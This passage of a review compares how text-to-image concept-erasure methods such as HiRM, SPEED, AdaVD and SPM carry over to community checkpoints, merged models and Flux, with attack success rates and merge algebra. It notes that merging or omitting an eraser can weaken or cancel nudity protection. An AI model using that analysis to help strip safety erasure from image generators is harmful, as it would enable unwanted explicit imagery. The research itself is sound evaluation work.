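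In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) tested their method, HiRM, with a U-Net tuned with a LoRA to produce images that people find more attractive. HiRM changes only the first block of the text encoder, but bases the change on the output of the last block. In the version they transferred, training pushes the final vectors for the concept towards random directions and does not involve the U-Net. In their samples, dogs disappear from the retuned model's pictures while the park behind them stays. UCE and MACE, which edit the U-Net, also removed the target but often altered backgrounds or unrelated subjects such as cats.

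This is a favourable case for the argument because the tuning changed the U-Net but not the text encoder. There are no scores for this case.

### Flux, and an encoder eraser that transferred poorly

Lee and colleagues do give numbers for Flux, a newer generator that has a different architecture and isn't derived from Stable Diffusion. It uses a CLIP text encoder too, so they could swap in the erased one. They also tested Diff-QuickFix, an older method that edits a single matrix in the encoder's first block so that the concept's name is encoded like a broader term. The table gives the share of images in which a detector found nudity. Ring-A-Bell and MMA are sets of attack prompts, and the Ring-A-Bell column is for the shortest of its three prompt lengths.

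| Model and encoder | Ring-A-Bell | MMA | I2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.4, original | 95.79% | 67.90% | 17.80% |
| SD v1.4, HiRM | 0.00% | 8.00% | 0.96% |
| SD v1.4, Diff-QuickFix | 6.32% | 21.20% | 2.02% |
| Flux, original | 88.42% | 25.40% | 4.49% |
| Flux, HiRM | 37.89% | 9.70% | 3.23% |
| Flux, Diff-QuickFix | 57.89% | 12.20% | 4.44% |

HiRM more than halves the success of both attacks on Flux, and the CLIP score on ordinary prompts stays at 0.308. It performs about as well against Ring-A-Bell as ESD does when trained directly on Flux (41.05%). But an attack that never worked on the erased SD v1.4 works more than a third of the time on Flux. The most likely reason is that Flux also encodes the prompt with T5, a second text encoder that HiRM leaves unchanged. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) moved their own erased encoders into Flux without modification, and Ring-A-Bell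 still succeeded 48.10% of the time.

Diff-QuickFix does worse on Flux. It barely changes the I2P result, and the longest Ring-A-Bell prompts still succeed 64% of the time. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that strong transfer is an advantage of HiRM rather than a property of all CLIP-based erasers. But in their own samples, Diff-QuickFix also transferred well to the preference-tuned U-Net, which limits that conclusion. The poor result on Flux is therefore weak evidence of how Diff-QuickFix would do on an ordinary derivative of Stable Diffusion v1.

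The Flux tests also support using both kinds of eraser together. Adding the HiRM encoder to ESD on Flux reduces the success rate of Ring-A-Bell attacks from 41.05% to 12.63%. A user can combine the two edits because they are in different parts of the model. The combination hasn't been tested on a community checkpoint.

### Reusable anchor embeddings

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Erase but Preserve*, leave the text encoder's weights unchanged and alter its output. For each cartoon character, they learn an anchor, a vector for an invented word that stands for a harmless substitute. They train the anchor to give pictures the same rough outline as the character without reproducing the character's details. When a prompt names the character, the program replaces the character's vectors with the anchor's once the overall layout has settled, which helps to preserve the background.

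On SD v1.4, a vision-language model recognised the characters in 66.9% of the original images and 6.0% of those generated after erasure, over 80 characters with 100 images each. On SD v1.5, it recognised them in 7.0% of images after erasure. Li and Fu's team state that anchors learned on v1.4 also work on v1.5, but the paper is unclear about whether the v1.5 score comes from reused anchors or new ones. It includes no community checkpoints.

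The paper limits reuse to models with the same text encoder architecture and vector size. As with LoRA files, matching shapes guarantee only that the anchor will load. The training loss also runs through the U-Net, so another U-Net might generate something different from the same anchor. The replacement depends on a list of names, so a prompt that describes Snoopy without naming him is left unchanged.

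Anchors have one practical advantage over a swapped encoder in that the checkpoint keeps its own encoder. A user could store only the learned word vector and let that encoder process it, but nobody has measured how well this works after the encoder has changed.

### Checkpoints with an altered encoder

Some fine-tuning programs train the text encoder along with the U-Net. Fuchi and Takagi cite a method, TextCraftor, that fine-tunes the encoder to improve image quality. A DreamBooth user may also get a better likeness if the encoder learns something about the rare word.

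Merging passes such changes on. Suppose one parent has the base encoder $T$ and the other has $T+E$, where $E$ is the change from fine-tuning. A weighted sum gives the merge

$$(1-M)\,T + M\,(T+E) = T + ME$$

If both parents have the original encoder, $E$ is zero and the merge also has the original encoder. Otherwise, the merge carries a diluted copy of the change. It is an open question how many popular checkpoints have an altered encoder, but subtracting the base encoder's weights from those of a given checkpoint's encoder easily shows whether it was changed.

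Swapping in an erased encoder discards $E$. In a DreamBooth checkpoint, the rare word could then fail to produce the right dog, or produce a worse likeness. Zhang's quality scores wouldn't measure this loss, because their prompts describe everyday scenes rather than what a checkpoint was trained to do. The table also has no control in which DreamShaper runs with the unedited v1.4 encoder. If DreamShaper's own encoder differs from v1.4's, some of the change in its scores comes from replacing that encoder rather than from the erasure.

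A user could try to keep both changes with the add difference formula. With $T_e$ as the erased encoder, the result would be

$$(T+E) + (T_e - T) = T_e + E$$

But this adds an erasure update to weights it wasn't trained on, which is the problem the shared encoder was supposed to avoid. The case for erasing in the encoder is strongest for checkpoints where $E$ is zero.

### Concepts that appear without a request

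Erasing a concept in the text encoder leaves the U-Net able to draw it. Zhang and colleagues showed this on SD v1.4 with an attack that learns a new word vector from pictures of the concept. After erasure, the attack brought back nudity 39.44% of the time and parachutes 48% of the time. A more ordinary problem is that the U-Net can draw the concept when the prompt doesn't mention it. *SPQR* (2025) notes that biased associations in training data can lead to unsafe images even from harmless prompts.

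Farashah and colleagues prove a bound that makes the difficulty precise. Let $R_c$ be the probability that a prompt asking for the concept still produces it after erasure, and $R_0$ the same probability for prompts that don't ask for it. Then

$$R_c \;\le\; R_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d$$

where $d$ measures how well a classifier can tell the two groups of prompts apart from their text vectors. It runs from 0, when no classifier does better than chance, to 2. An encoder eraser works by making $d$ small. On the base model $R_0$ is close to zero by assumption, so a small $d$ is enough.

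On a derived checkpoint, $R_0$ can be much larger. Suppose a checkpoint produces nudity for 30% of harmless prompts about people. Even a perfect encoder, with $d=0$, would leave nudity in 30% of the images from explicit prompts, since the U-Net could no longer distinguish the two kinds of prompt. To lower that rate, the encoder would also have to change the vectors for harmless prompts, which would change their images.

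The bound holds only if the classifiers that define $d$ include those that track what the particular U-Net draws. This condition also matters for transfer, because a trace of the concept that has no effect on v1.4's images may be enough for DreamShaper to draw it. The same encoder can therefore have a small $d$ for one U-Net and a larger one for another.

How serious this is depends on the concept. Few checkpoints will generate Snoopy when the prompt doesn't mention him. Nudity is harder because prompts can lead to it without mentioning it. Zhang's team had a language model remove any prompts that might do so from their list of ordinary prompts. The ASR was 21.13% with that filter and 38.03% without it. HiRM reduced the I2P result on SD v1.4 from 17.80% to 0.96%, which shows that erasing in the encoder can still suppress most nudity on a base model when many of the prompts don't name it.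 There is no such measurement for DreamShaper or Protogen. Running a nudity detector over the images that Zhang's team generated for the FID scores would estimate $R_0$ for each.

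## The case for erasing each checkpoint separately

Lyu's adapters and Zhang's encoder are worth reusing because they take hours to train. Some newer methods take only seconds and compute the erasure from the weights of the model that will generate the images. If computing an eraser for DreamShaper takes four seconds, it matters much less whether one made for SD v1.4 still works on it.

Two such methods come from the same pair of joint first authors. SPEED, by Li and colleagues, edits the model's weights once. *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes AdaVD, which intervenes at every step of generation without changing the weights.

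### How SPEED computes a weight edit

Both methods work in the cross-attention layers, where the text enters the U-Net. Each layer multiplies the text vectors by two weight matrices to produce keys, which mostly determine where in the picture a word takes effect, and values, which determine what appears there. SPEED edits only the value matrices. In Li's tests, editing the keys alone lowered the CLIP score for Van Gogh only from 28.75 to 27.67, while editing the values lowered it to 26.29. Editing both lowered it to 26.24 but did more damage to other painters' styles.

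The calculation represents each concept by one text vector. It starts from the target $c_{\text{tar}}$, a neutral concept $c_{\text{neu}}$ ("art" for Van Gogh, an empty string for Snoopy) and a list of concepts to keep. From that list it finds the null space, the set of directions that no kept concept uses. The matrix $P$ strips a vector down to its part in the null space, so $Pc = 0$ for every kept concept $c$. SPEED then solves

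$$\min_{\Delta}\;\big\|(W+\Delta P)\,c_{\text{tar}} - W c_{\text{neu}}\big\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2$$

The first term makes the layer treat the target like the neutral concept, and the second keeps the edit small. This problem has an exact solution, so no training is needed. For a single target, leaving aside one extra constraint, it works out to

$$\Delta P = \frac{W(c_{\text{neu}}-c_{\text{tar}})\,(Pc_{\text{tar}})^{\top}}{1+q}, \qquad q = \|Pc_{\text{tar}}\|^2$$

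This is a rank-1 update of the same form as one of SPM's pairs, with $Pc_{\text{tar}}$ detecting the concept and $W(c_{\text{neu}}-c_{\text{tar}})$ supplying the correction. Kept concepts are not corrected because they have no component in the null space. The target moves a fraction $q/(1+q)$ of the way to the neutral concept, so $q = 9$ would move it 90% of the way. A target that lies mostly in the span of the kept concepts has a small $q$ and hardly moves.

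A long list of kept concepts is therefore a problem. Text vectors in SD v1 have 768 dimensions, and Li's list of fictional characters has 1,352 names, enough to span every direction. SPEED shortens the list by first computing an edit with no protection and dropping the concepts that this edit disturbs less than average. It then adds slightly altered copies of the remaining concepts and filters those too. SPEED also keeps the layer's response to the empty prompt and to the marker that begins every prompt unchanged. When Li's team erased Van Gogh, these refinements together reduced the average FID for four other styles from 50.4 to 29.4.

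On SD v1.4, SPEED handles long lists of targets much better than SPM. After it erased 100 celebrities, a face-recognition program identified them in 5.9% of their portraits. The program identified 100 other celebrities in 85.5% of theirs, down from 89.7% before the edit. SPEED's results on ordinary objects are less consistent. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), who propose a rival method called OCE in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, found that CLIP still recognised an airplane in 58% of images after SPEED erased airplanes, but recognised a cat in only 0.4% after it erased cats.

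### What recomputing the edit corrects

In the solution above, the model's weights appear only as the left factor $W$. Everything else comes from the text encoder, although $W$ also somewhat affects which concepts stay in the list. We can therefore work out what a user gains by recomputing the edit instead of copying it from the base model.

Take a derived checkpoint with the original text encoder and a value matrix $W' = W_0 + D$, and suppose the edit moves the target all the way to the neutral concept. A recomputed edit makes the layer's output for the target $W'c_{\text{neu}}$, as intended. An edit copied from the base model gives

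$$W'c_{\text{tar}} + W_0(c_{\text{neu}}-c_{\text{tar}}) \;=\; W'c_{\text{neu}} + D(c_{\text{tar}}-c_{\text{neu}})$$

The last term is the error from copying the old edit. It is zero if fine-tuning didn't change the value matrices or changed the response to both concepts equally. In those cases, the old edit works as well as a new one. The error could be large if someone fine-tuned the model on pictures of the target concept. Li and colleagues don't measure it on any checkpoint.

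Recomputing the erasure for each checkpoint doesn't help with concepts that appear in images when the user didn't ask for them. SPEED shares this limitation with methods that erase concepts in the text encoder, because editing the value matrix has the same effect as changing the text vectors before they reach it.

### How AdaVD removes the target during generation

AdaVD works on the values themselves. At each cross-attention layer it computes the value vector $v$ of every token in the prompt, and the value vector $v_t$ of the target's name. For a name of several tokens it uses the last one, because CLIP's encoder lets each token take in the ones before it, so "gogh" already carries "Van". It then subtracts from $v$ some multiple of the part that points along $v_t$:

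$$v_{\text{new}} = v - \delta\,\frac{v_t\cdot v}{v_t\cdot v_t}\,v_t, \qquad \delta = \frac{2}{1+e^{-100\,(\cos(v_t,\,v)\,-\,0.93)}}$$

With the settings for characters, styles and celebrities, $\delta$ equals 1 at a cosine of 0.93, and the subtraction removes the target's direction exactly. Wang and colleagues give the similarity of Mickey to Snoopy as 0.65, where $\delta$ is nearly zero, so a Snoopy eraser leaves Mickey alone. For an exact match, $\delta$ is almost 2, which reverses the target's component instead of removing it. To erase several targets at once, the method first constructs perpendicular directions that span all of them.

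This switch is very selective. In Wang's tests on SD v1.4, erasing Snoopy with AdaVD lowered Snoopy's CLIP score from 28.5 to 20.3, while the FID for Mickey was 5.7, compared with 33.1 for SPM. But AdaVD can miss a concept that other words in the prompt evoke. A prompt that called *The Starry Night* a masterpiece in Van Gogh's style still produced his style until Wang and colleagues doubled the erasure strength or added "Starry Night" as a second target.

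On a derived checkpoint, AdaVD computes both $v$ and $v_t$ with that checkpoint's own weights, so only the code and settings carry over. But a publisher can't build AdaVD into a checkpoint file, and anyone running the model can leave it out. Li and colleagues raise this objection to methods that operate outside the weights in general, and it also applies to separately loaded adapters.

### Sample images from the community checkpoints

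Both methods were tested on community checkpoints using sample images. Li's team used prompts that combined Snoopy with Van Gogh's style on DreamShaper and Realistic Vision, and erased one or both. In the images, what was erased disappears and the rest stays. Wang's team erased Tom Cruise from Realistic Vision, Spongebob from DreamShaper and Pikachu from ChilloutMix, and in each case showed that the model could still generate a related character or celebrity. They also repeated the Snoopy and Van Gogh test on DreamShaper and Realistic Vision, and ran a similar one with a mouse and a dog.

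These samples are about as persuasive as Lyu's. The ChilloutMix test is easier than Lyu's because that checkpoint was not tuned to produce Pikachu. Neither team used the same checkpoint to compare a recomputed eraser with one copied from the base model. That comparison would show whether recomputing is worth the effort.

For nudity, the evidence on AdaVD conflicts even for base models. Wang's team reports that it removed about 85% of detected nude items on SD v1.4. In *ActErase*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran it on SD v1.5 and still found 582 of the original 665. The CLIP score on ordinary prompts also fell from 31.4 to 15.0 in their run, so the images no longer matched their prompts at all. Wang's samples look nothing like that, so the second test most likely had a problem with its settings or code. A user who reruns a method on a new checkpoint could have the same problem.

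### Two meanings of "transferability"

Li, Wang and the OCE team use "transferability" to mean that their method works when rerun on another model, while Lee and colleagues use it to mean putting the same trained encoder into another model. The two claims are independent. For example, ESD works on Flux when trained there, but ESD weights from SD v1.4 wouldn't load because the layers have different shapes.

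Most of the 2026 papers that test several models make the first claim. *ActErase* records activations for a harmless prompt, substitutes them into parts of the U-Net's feed-forward layers during generation, and repeats the procedure on SDXL and SD3. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) applies its method, CeFlune, separately to five base models. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) applies ESD separately to three. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) covers SD v1.4, SD v1.5 and Flux. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) works directly on Flux and compares its method with older ones adapted to that model.

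| Eraser | What carries over | Other models tested | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM (Lyu) | Trained weights | SD v1.5, ChilloutMix, Realistic Vision, DreamShaper | Images |
| AdvUnlearn (Zhang) | Trained weights | SD v1.5, DreamShaper, Protogen | Scores |
| HiRM (Lee and colleagues) | Trained weights | Preference-tuned U-Net; Flux | Images; scores |
| SPEED (Li and colleagues) | Method | DreamShaper, Realistic Vision, SDXL, SD3 | Images |
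| AdaVD (Wang and colleagues) | Method | ChilloutMix, DreamShaper, Realistic Vision, SDXL, SD3 | Images |
| OCE (Sun, Yu and colleagues) | Method | Flux | Scores for nudity, otherwise images |
| ActErase (Sun, Zhong and colleagues) | Method | SDXL, SD3 | Scores for nudity |
| CeFlune (*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*) | Method | SD v2, SDXL, SD3, Flux | Scores |
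| ESD (*You Can't Have It Both Ways*) | Method | SDXL, Flux | Scores |

In the table, all scores for methods that are rerun for each checkpoint come from published base models. The only scores on community checkpoints are for transferred encoders, so the case for recomputing the erasure on community checkpoints has no scores from those checkpoints to support it.

A method can also do much worse when it is rerun on a new model. ActErase did well on both of its additional models, reducing the share of I2P prompts that produced nudity from about 7% to under 0.5%. But CeFlune's average erasure rate, which was 96.8% on SD v1.4 and SD3 and 93.2% on Flux, was only 76.8% on SD v2 and 74.6% on SDXL. OCE, which rotates weight matrices instead of adding to them, cut the success rate of Ring-A-Bell attacks from 98% to 5% on SD v1.4, but only from 93% to 43% on Flux. According to *Empty SPACE* (2026),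 the usual formula-based edits often fail on SDXL.

An erasure method can remove a concept about equally well from different models but damage other concepts more in some of them. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, ESD scored 75 on SD v1.4, 77 on SDXL and 78 on Flux for erasing dogs. Its scores for preserving other concepts were 93.5, 77.1 and 35.6 respectively, though according to the paper these aren't strictly comparable across architectures. DreamShaper is a fine-tune of SD v1.5, which is a much smaller change than a new architecture, so these gaps probably overstate the risk for it.

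### What a separate edit costs

In Li's timings, SPEED takes 3.6 seconds to erase nudity and 5 seconds to erase 100 celebrities. MACE, an older method that involves training, takes 29 minutes for the same 100. According to the OCE paper, SPEED's figure leaves out the time spent preparing its list of concepts to keep. OCE itself takes 4.3 seconds for the 100 celebrities, plus 3 seconds for a calculation on ordinary captions. That calculation depends only on the text encoder, so checkpoints with the same encoder could share it.

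At 5 seconds per model, erasing 100 celebrities from fifty checkpoints takes just over four minutes, while training 100 SPM adapters takes 120 GPU hours by Lyu's formula. Even for a single concept, at 3.6 seconds per model, training an SPM adapter would save time only after 1,200 checkpoints. Including the unreported preparation time would lower that number, but the preparation would have to be very long for SPM to regain its advantage.

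AdaVD shifts computation from preparation to image generation. For ten concepts, Wang's team measured 4 seconds of preparation and then 1.8 seconds per image, compared with 1.7 for SPM and 0.9 for models with edited weights. SPEED would therefore suit a busy image service better, because it adds nothing to the time per image.

Supporters of adapters can reply that someone still has to run, check and store an edit for every checkpoint. Running the edits is easy for a company that hosts the checkpoints, but harder for someone who publishes an eraser, because they have no access to private fine-tunes or to merges that don't exist yet. They would have to publish the code and rely on each user to run it correctly.

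Checking takes hours per checkpoint, far longer than the edit itself. A transferred adapter needs the same check, so the checking time is a weak argument for adapters.

Storing a separate edit for each checkpoint takes little space. A SPEED edit has a rank no higher than the number of erased concepts. For one concept in SD v1, the edit can be stored as about 25,000 numbers in a 50-kilobyte file, which avoids keeping a second multi-gigabyte copy of the checkpoint. However, each file is specific to one checkpoint, and the software would load it onto the wrong one without warning.

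The better argument for reuse is that quick edits are less robust. On SD v1.4, the attack that succeeds 21% of the time against AdvUnlearn succeeds 75% of the time against SPEED. An extra step that edits against attack prompts lowers this to 45% and brings the total time to 4.5 seconds. For nudity, hours of training still give protection that a quick edit lacks, at least on the base model. On DreamShaper, 61% of attacks succeed against the transferred AdvUnlearn encoder. A SPEED edit recomputed with the extra step would be the better choice there if it did as well as on SD v1.4, but Li's team hasn't tested this.

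## Whether the eraser still acts correctly on changed weights

A reused eraser adds the same numbers to a derived checkpoint as to the base model. It is worth recomputing only if those numbers no longer work correctly. That can happen because a layer receives a different input, or because it now produces a different output from the same input.

### The algebra of a transfer

Take one layer of the U-Net and an eraser of SPM's form, $\Delta = v_{\text{sig}}v_{\text{reg}}^{\top}$, loaded at strength $s$. Give the base model a prompt for the target concept and call the layer's input $x$. The layer returns

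$$y = W_0x + s\,(v_{\text{reg}}\cdot x)\,v_{\text{sig}}$$

On the derived checkpoint the layer's weights are $W_0+D$. Fine-tuning has changed the earlier layers too, so the same prompt and starting noise produce a different input, $x+e$, and the output is

$$y' = (W_0+D)(x+e) + s\,(v_{\text{reg}}\cdot x)\,v_{\text{sig}} + s\,(v_{\text{reg}}\cdot e)\,v_{\text{sig}}$$

The first term is what the checkpoint would compute without an eraser. The second is the same correction as in the base model, and the third is an error in the size of that correction. Only the part of $e$ that lies along $v_{\text{reg}}$ contributes to the error, so a fine-tune can alter the inputs a great deal without affecting the correction. But the correction always points along $v_{\text{sig}}$. If fine-tuning has moved the concept to another direction, the size of the correction can change, but its direction can't change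 to match.

Erasure can be incomplete on a derived checkpoint even when the layer's input is unchanged ($e=0$). Suppose the eraser cancels the concept completely on the base model, so that $W_0x+\Delta x=0$. The same layer in the derived checkpoint then outputs $Dx$, which is what fine-tuning added to the layer's response to the concept. A SPEED edit copied from the base model leaves the same kind of remainder.

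The two problems affect different layers. The key and value matrices in cross-attention take the text vectors as their input. If a checkpoint keeps the base model's text encoder, $e$ is zero for these matrices at every step, and an eraser confined to them detects the concept exactly as it did on the base model. SPM also has pairs in the U-Net's other linear and convolutional layers, where the input depends on the partly denoised image and on every earlier layer. This favours erasers confined to the key and value matrices for transfer, but for nudity it conflicts with the advice from Gandikota's team to edit the layers outside cross-attention.

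### A two-dimensional layer

A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows why raising the adapter strength is not a general repair. Let $W_0$ be the identity, which passes its input through unchanged, and let $v_{\text{reg}}=(1,0)$ and $v_{\text{sig}}=(-1,0)$. With the eraser loaded, the layer computes

$$(x_1,\,x_2)\;\longmapsto\;\big((1-s)\,x_1,\;x_2\big)$$

On the base model the concept arrives as $(1,0)$. At the default strength of 1 the output is $(0,0)$, and the erasure is complete.

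Now suppose that fine-tuning the earlier layers turns the concept's input into $(0.8, 0.6)$, which has the same length as before but a different direction. At strength 1, the eraser removes the 0.8 and leaves $(0, 0.6)$. At strength 2, the output is $(-0.8, 0.6)$, which is as long as the original signal. No value of $s$ affects the 0.6, because $v_{\text{sig}}$ has no component in that direction. An eraser trained on the new checkpoint could use $(0.8, 0.6)$ for $v_{\text{reg}}$ and its negative for $v_{\text{sig}}$, and would remove the whole signal.

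The remainder grows quickly with the angle between the old and new directions. At strength 1, about 31% of the signal's length remains when the cosine of that angle is 0.95, and 60% remains when it is 0.8.

A stronger setting can still appear to work. If the next layer responds only to the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$, its response falls to zero at a strength of about 1.56. The output at that strength is $(-0.45, 0.6)$, a signal of length 0.75 that means something else or nothing. In a real network, the concept could disappear while the rest of the picture gets worse.

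The same fine-tune can also make the eraser damage a concept it should preserve. On the base model, the eraser leaves a neighbouring concept at $(0,1)$ unchanged. If the earlier layers rotate that concept along with the target, it reaches the eraser as $(-0.6, 0.8)$, and the eraser reduces it to $(0, 0.8)$.

Real layers have hundreds of dimensions, and SPM acts in many layers, so a later pair may erase what an earlier one misses. A miss can also change the inputs to later layers and make erasure there worse. The example shows how a transfer can fail, but not how often fine-tuning rotates a concept this far.

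### What merging does to an eraser

Let two parents be $A=W_0+D_A$ and $B=W_0+D_B$. The two merge formulas give

- Weighted sum: $W_0+(1-M)D_A+M D_B$
- Add difference, with the base model as $C$: $W_0+D_A+M D_B$

A weighted sum dilutes each parent's own changes, including any eraser folded into its weights, while add difference keeps all of $A$'s changes and adds a chosen share of $B$'s. If $A$ contains the eraser's weight change $\Delta$ and $B$ doesn't, a 50:50 weighted sum contains $\tfrac12\Delta$. Merging the result 50:50 with another checkpoint that lacks $\Delta$ leaves $\tfrac14\Delta$, and a third such merge leaves $\tfrac18\Delta$. An eraser loaded after merging is applied at full strength, however many merges came before.

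The table gives the strength of the eraser in the finished merge for each place it could have been.

| Where the eraser is | Weighted sum, $M=0.5$ | Add difference, $M=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| In $A$ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| In $B$ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| In both $A$ and $B$ | 1 | 2 |
| In both $B$ and $C$ | no $C$ | 0 |
| In $C$ only | no $C$ | −1 |
| Loaded after merging | 1 | 1 |

In an add-difference merge, if someone fine-tunes an erased base model and then subtracts that same erased base, the eraser cancels out and only the fine-tuning carries over. If only the subtracted model contains the eraser, the merge gets the eraser with its sign reversed, which would tend to strengthen the concept.

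Halving an eraser's strength doesn't necessarily halve its effect. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) merged a Stable Diffusion checkpoint with an erased copy of itself in varying proportions. As the erased copy's share increased, pictures of the target looked unchanged over a wide range, and a classifier recognised it nearly 100% of the time. Recognition then dropped sharply to zero, at a point that differed between concepts. A 50:50 merge could therefore erase one concept entirely and leave another untouched, even if both erasers worked perfectly in the parent checkpoint.

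This experiment comes closest to testing a controlled range of merges. But the two models differed only in the erasure, so it measures how merging dilutes the erasure, not the effect of a fine-tune's own changes. Nobody appears to have loaded one eraser onto a graded series of merges between a base model and a community checkpoint. It would not be hard to merge SD v1.5 with Realistic Vision at $M=0$, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, load the same SPM file onto each merge, and measure the erasure on the same prompts.

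The algebra gives a rough prediction for such tests. If $D_A$ and $D_B$ are equally large and perpendicular, a 50:50 weighted sum is 0.71 times as far from the base model as either parent, and an add-difference merge at $M=1$ is 1.41 times as far. An eraser trained on the base model should therefore work better on the weighted sum than on the parents, and worse on the add-difference merge than on the parents. Ilharco and colleagues found that weight differences for different tasks were close to perpendicular in CLIP image classifiers. Community checkpoints often share ancestors, so their differences probably overlap more, and a weighted sum's distance from the base model would be closer to that of its parents.

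Two weight changes can be perpendicular and still interfere. In the two-dimensional layer example, the fine-tune changes only earlier layers and the eraser changes only that layer, so the two updates are exactly perpendicular, but the erasure still fails. Perpendicular weight differences are sometimes taken as a sign that two changes won't interfere, and Ilharco and colleagues give some support for this. When they added two updates, each trained separately from the same base, the combined classifier kept on average 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy, and with all eight updates it kept 91.2%. But they tested updates that remove an ability only on the original models.

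### How similar a checkpoint's weights are to the base model's

In *LoRA-X*, Farhadzadeh and colleagues compare the weights of related models directly. Their method splits a weight matrix into output directions $U$, input directions $V$ and a strength for each pair, known as a singular value. For the output directions of two models, the similarity is

$$\Phi = \frac{\|U_1^{\top}U_2\|_F^2}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of directions compared and the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $U_1^{\top}U_2$. It is 1 if both sets span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. Between SD v1.5 and Realistic Vision v3.0 it is above 0.8 in the attention layers, which the team takes as a sign that adapters can move directly from one to the other.

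This is weaker evidence for an eraser than it looks, because $\Phi$ measures whether two layers use the same space, not whether a particular concept has kept its direction within that space. In the two-dimensional example, the layer's weights span the whole plane before and after fine-tuning, so $\Phi$ is 1 while 60% of the signal survives. $\Phi$ is 1 for any two square matrices of full rank if it counts all the directions. A more relevant test would run the same prompts and noise through both models and compare $v_{\text{reg}}\cdot x$ and the direction of $x$ layer by layer. None of the transfer studies described so far reports this test.

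LoRA-X adapters transfer well. They change only the strengths of the 320 strongest existing directions in each layer and add no new ones. On Realistic Vision, a transferred adapter for the BlueFire style scored 0.332 for image quality and fit to the prompt, compared with 0.331 for one trained directly on that checkpoint. Nobody seems to have trained an eraser under this constraint.

Ordinary LoRAs did much worse in the same paper. The team moved a rank-32 BlueFire LoRA from SD v1.5 to SD Efficient v1.0, a pruned and distilled version from which they had removed the largest attention blocks. The transferred LoRA scored 0.247, 22% below the 0.315 for a LoRA trained on SD Efficient itself. In the team's later paper, the same model scores 0.238 with no LoRA, so the transfer had lost almost all of the benefit.

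However, most of that loss probably came from the transfer procedure, which projected the LoRA onto the directions that the new model's weights span and discarded the rest. ProLoRA, from the later paper by Farhadzadeh and colleagues, also carries over a part that lies outside those directions, and it scored 0.306 on the same transfer. Loading an adapter file in the usual way discards nothing, so the 22% drop is a poor estimate of what would happen to an eraser.

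### How much of a style survives the transfer

ProLoRA's results on Realistic Vision matter more here because that model is an ordinary community checkpoint with every layer in place. On the Paintings prompts, however, Realistic Vision scores higher with no LoRA (0.311) than with either the transferred LoRA or the natively trained one, so the quality score can't show whether the style transferred.

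Farhadzadeh and colleagues also measured how far the pictures' style was from that of pictures made with a LoRA trained on the target checkpoint itself, with lower values meaning a closer match. The last column shows the share of the original gap that the transferred LoRA closed.

| Target | Style | No LoRA | Transferred | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision | BlueFire | 0.0084 | 0.0061 | 27% |
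| Realistic Vision | Paintings | 0.0049 | 0.0034 | 31% |
| Realistic Vision | Origami | 0.0065 | 0.0039 | 40% |
| SD Efficient | BlueFire | 0.0071 | 0.0025 | 65% |
| SD Efficient | Paintings | 0.0038 | 0.0026 | 32% |
| SD Efficient | Origami | 0.0079 | 0.0025 | 68% |

By this measure, much of the style's effect is missing on Realistic Vision. The percentages are probably too low, because two batches of pictures from the same LoRA would also score slightly above zero, and the paper doesn't report that minimum. Even so, the pruned model did as well or better for all three styles, although its architecture had changed and Realistic Vision's hadn't. This may be because Realistic Vision's training gave it a strong photographic look that competes with the added style. If so, a matching architecture is a poor guide to whether an adapter will work.

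How well plain copying works also depends on the adapter. LoRAs for particular subjects, such as one dog or one backpack, worked better than the origami style LoRA when copied from SDXL to the distilled SSD-1B. They scored 0.475 on a measure of likeness when copied and 0.539 when trained on SSD-1B, compared with 0.352 for no LoRA, so copying kept about two thirds of the benefit. A copied LoRA that speeds up generation lowered the quality score to 0.276, compared with 0.315 for ProLoRA.

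The only test of copying a LoRA unchanged between models with identical layers used a language model, TinyLlama. A LoRA copied from one training snapshot to a second scored 0.763 on a text-generation test, compared with 0.788 for a LoRA trained on the second snapshot. The loss is small, but the paper gives no score without a LoRA, so we can't tell how much of the benefit remained.

### Why an eraser may fail where a style succeeds

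All these adapters add something to the picture. If a style adapter responds at 80% of its usual strength, the style is slightly weaker, and few users would mind. An eraser instead has to cancel a signal that the checkpoint itself produces, and whatever it fails to cancel passes to the next layer. If the two-dimensional layer had a third output for a style and a style adapter wrote to it, the changed input $(0.8, 0.6)$ would give 0.8 of the style. With the same input, the eraser leaves 0.6 of the concept, which could be enough to draw it in full, going by the results of Lee, Mai and colleagues.

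A style adapter can act on almost every input, but an eraser must leave unrelated pictures intact, so training narrows its response to the target. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) show how narrow that response can be in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*. They searched for text vectors at various distances from "Van Gogh" that would make SD v1.4 produce images in his style. ESD blocked the vectors close to his name, but in the sample images his style returned with vectors further away. These tests changed the text vectors, not the U-Net's weights, so it is an inference that an eraser would also fail to block an altered activation inside a derived checkpoint.

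Pham and colleagues propose erasing a concept without depending on a prompt, by fine-tuning a model to produce the concept and then subtracting a multiple of the resulting weight change. They tested this on a toy model that draws handwritten digits, searching a grid of inputs for any that would bring back an erased zero. Inputs were less likely to bring it back after subtraction than after prompt-based fine-tuning. The method is a reasonable candidate for transfer because it isn't tied to particular prompts for the concept. But it still assumes that the derived checkpoint stores the concept in roughly the same weights. The right multiple may also differ between checkpoints, and too large a multiple damages other pictures.

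An eraser may also need to be more reliable than a style adapter. Failing on one picture in twenty still leaves a style adapter useful, but it may be unacceptable for a nudity eraser.

Suppressing a concept is easier than producing a style in one respect, because a Snoopy eraser succeeds with any picture that isn't Snoopy, while a style adapter has to produce a particular look. A somewhat wrong correction may therefore still be good enough for an eraser, which would fit the samples from Lyu's team. Whether style adapters work on changed weights doesn't settle whether erasers do.

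### An eraser moved to a faster model

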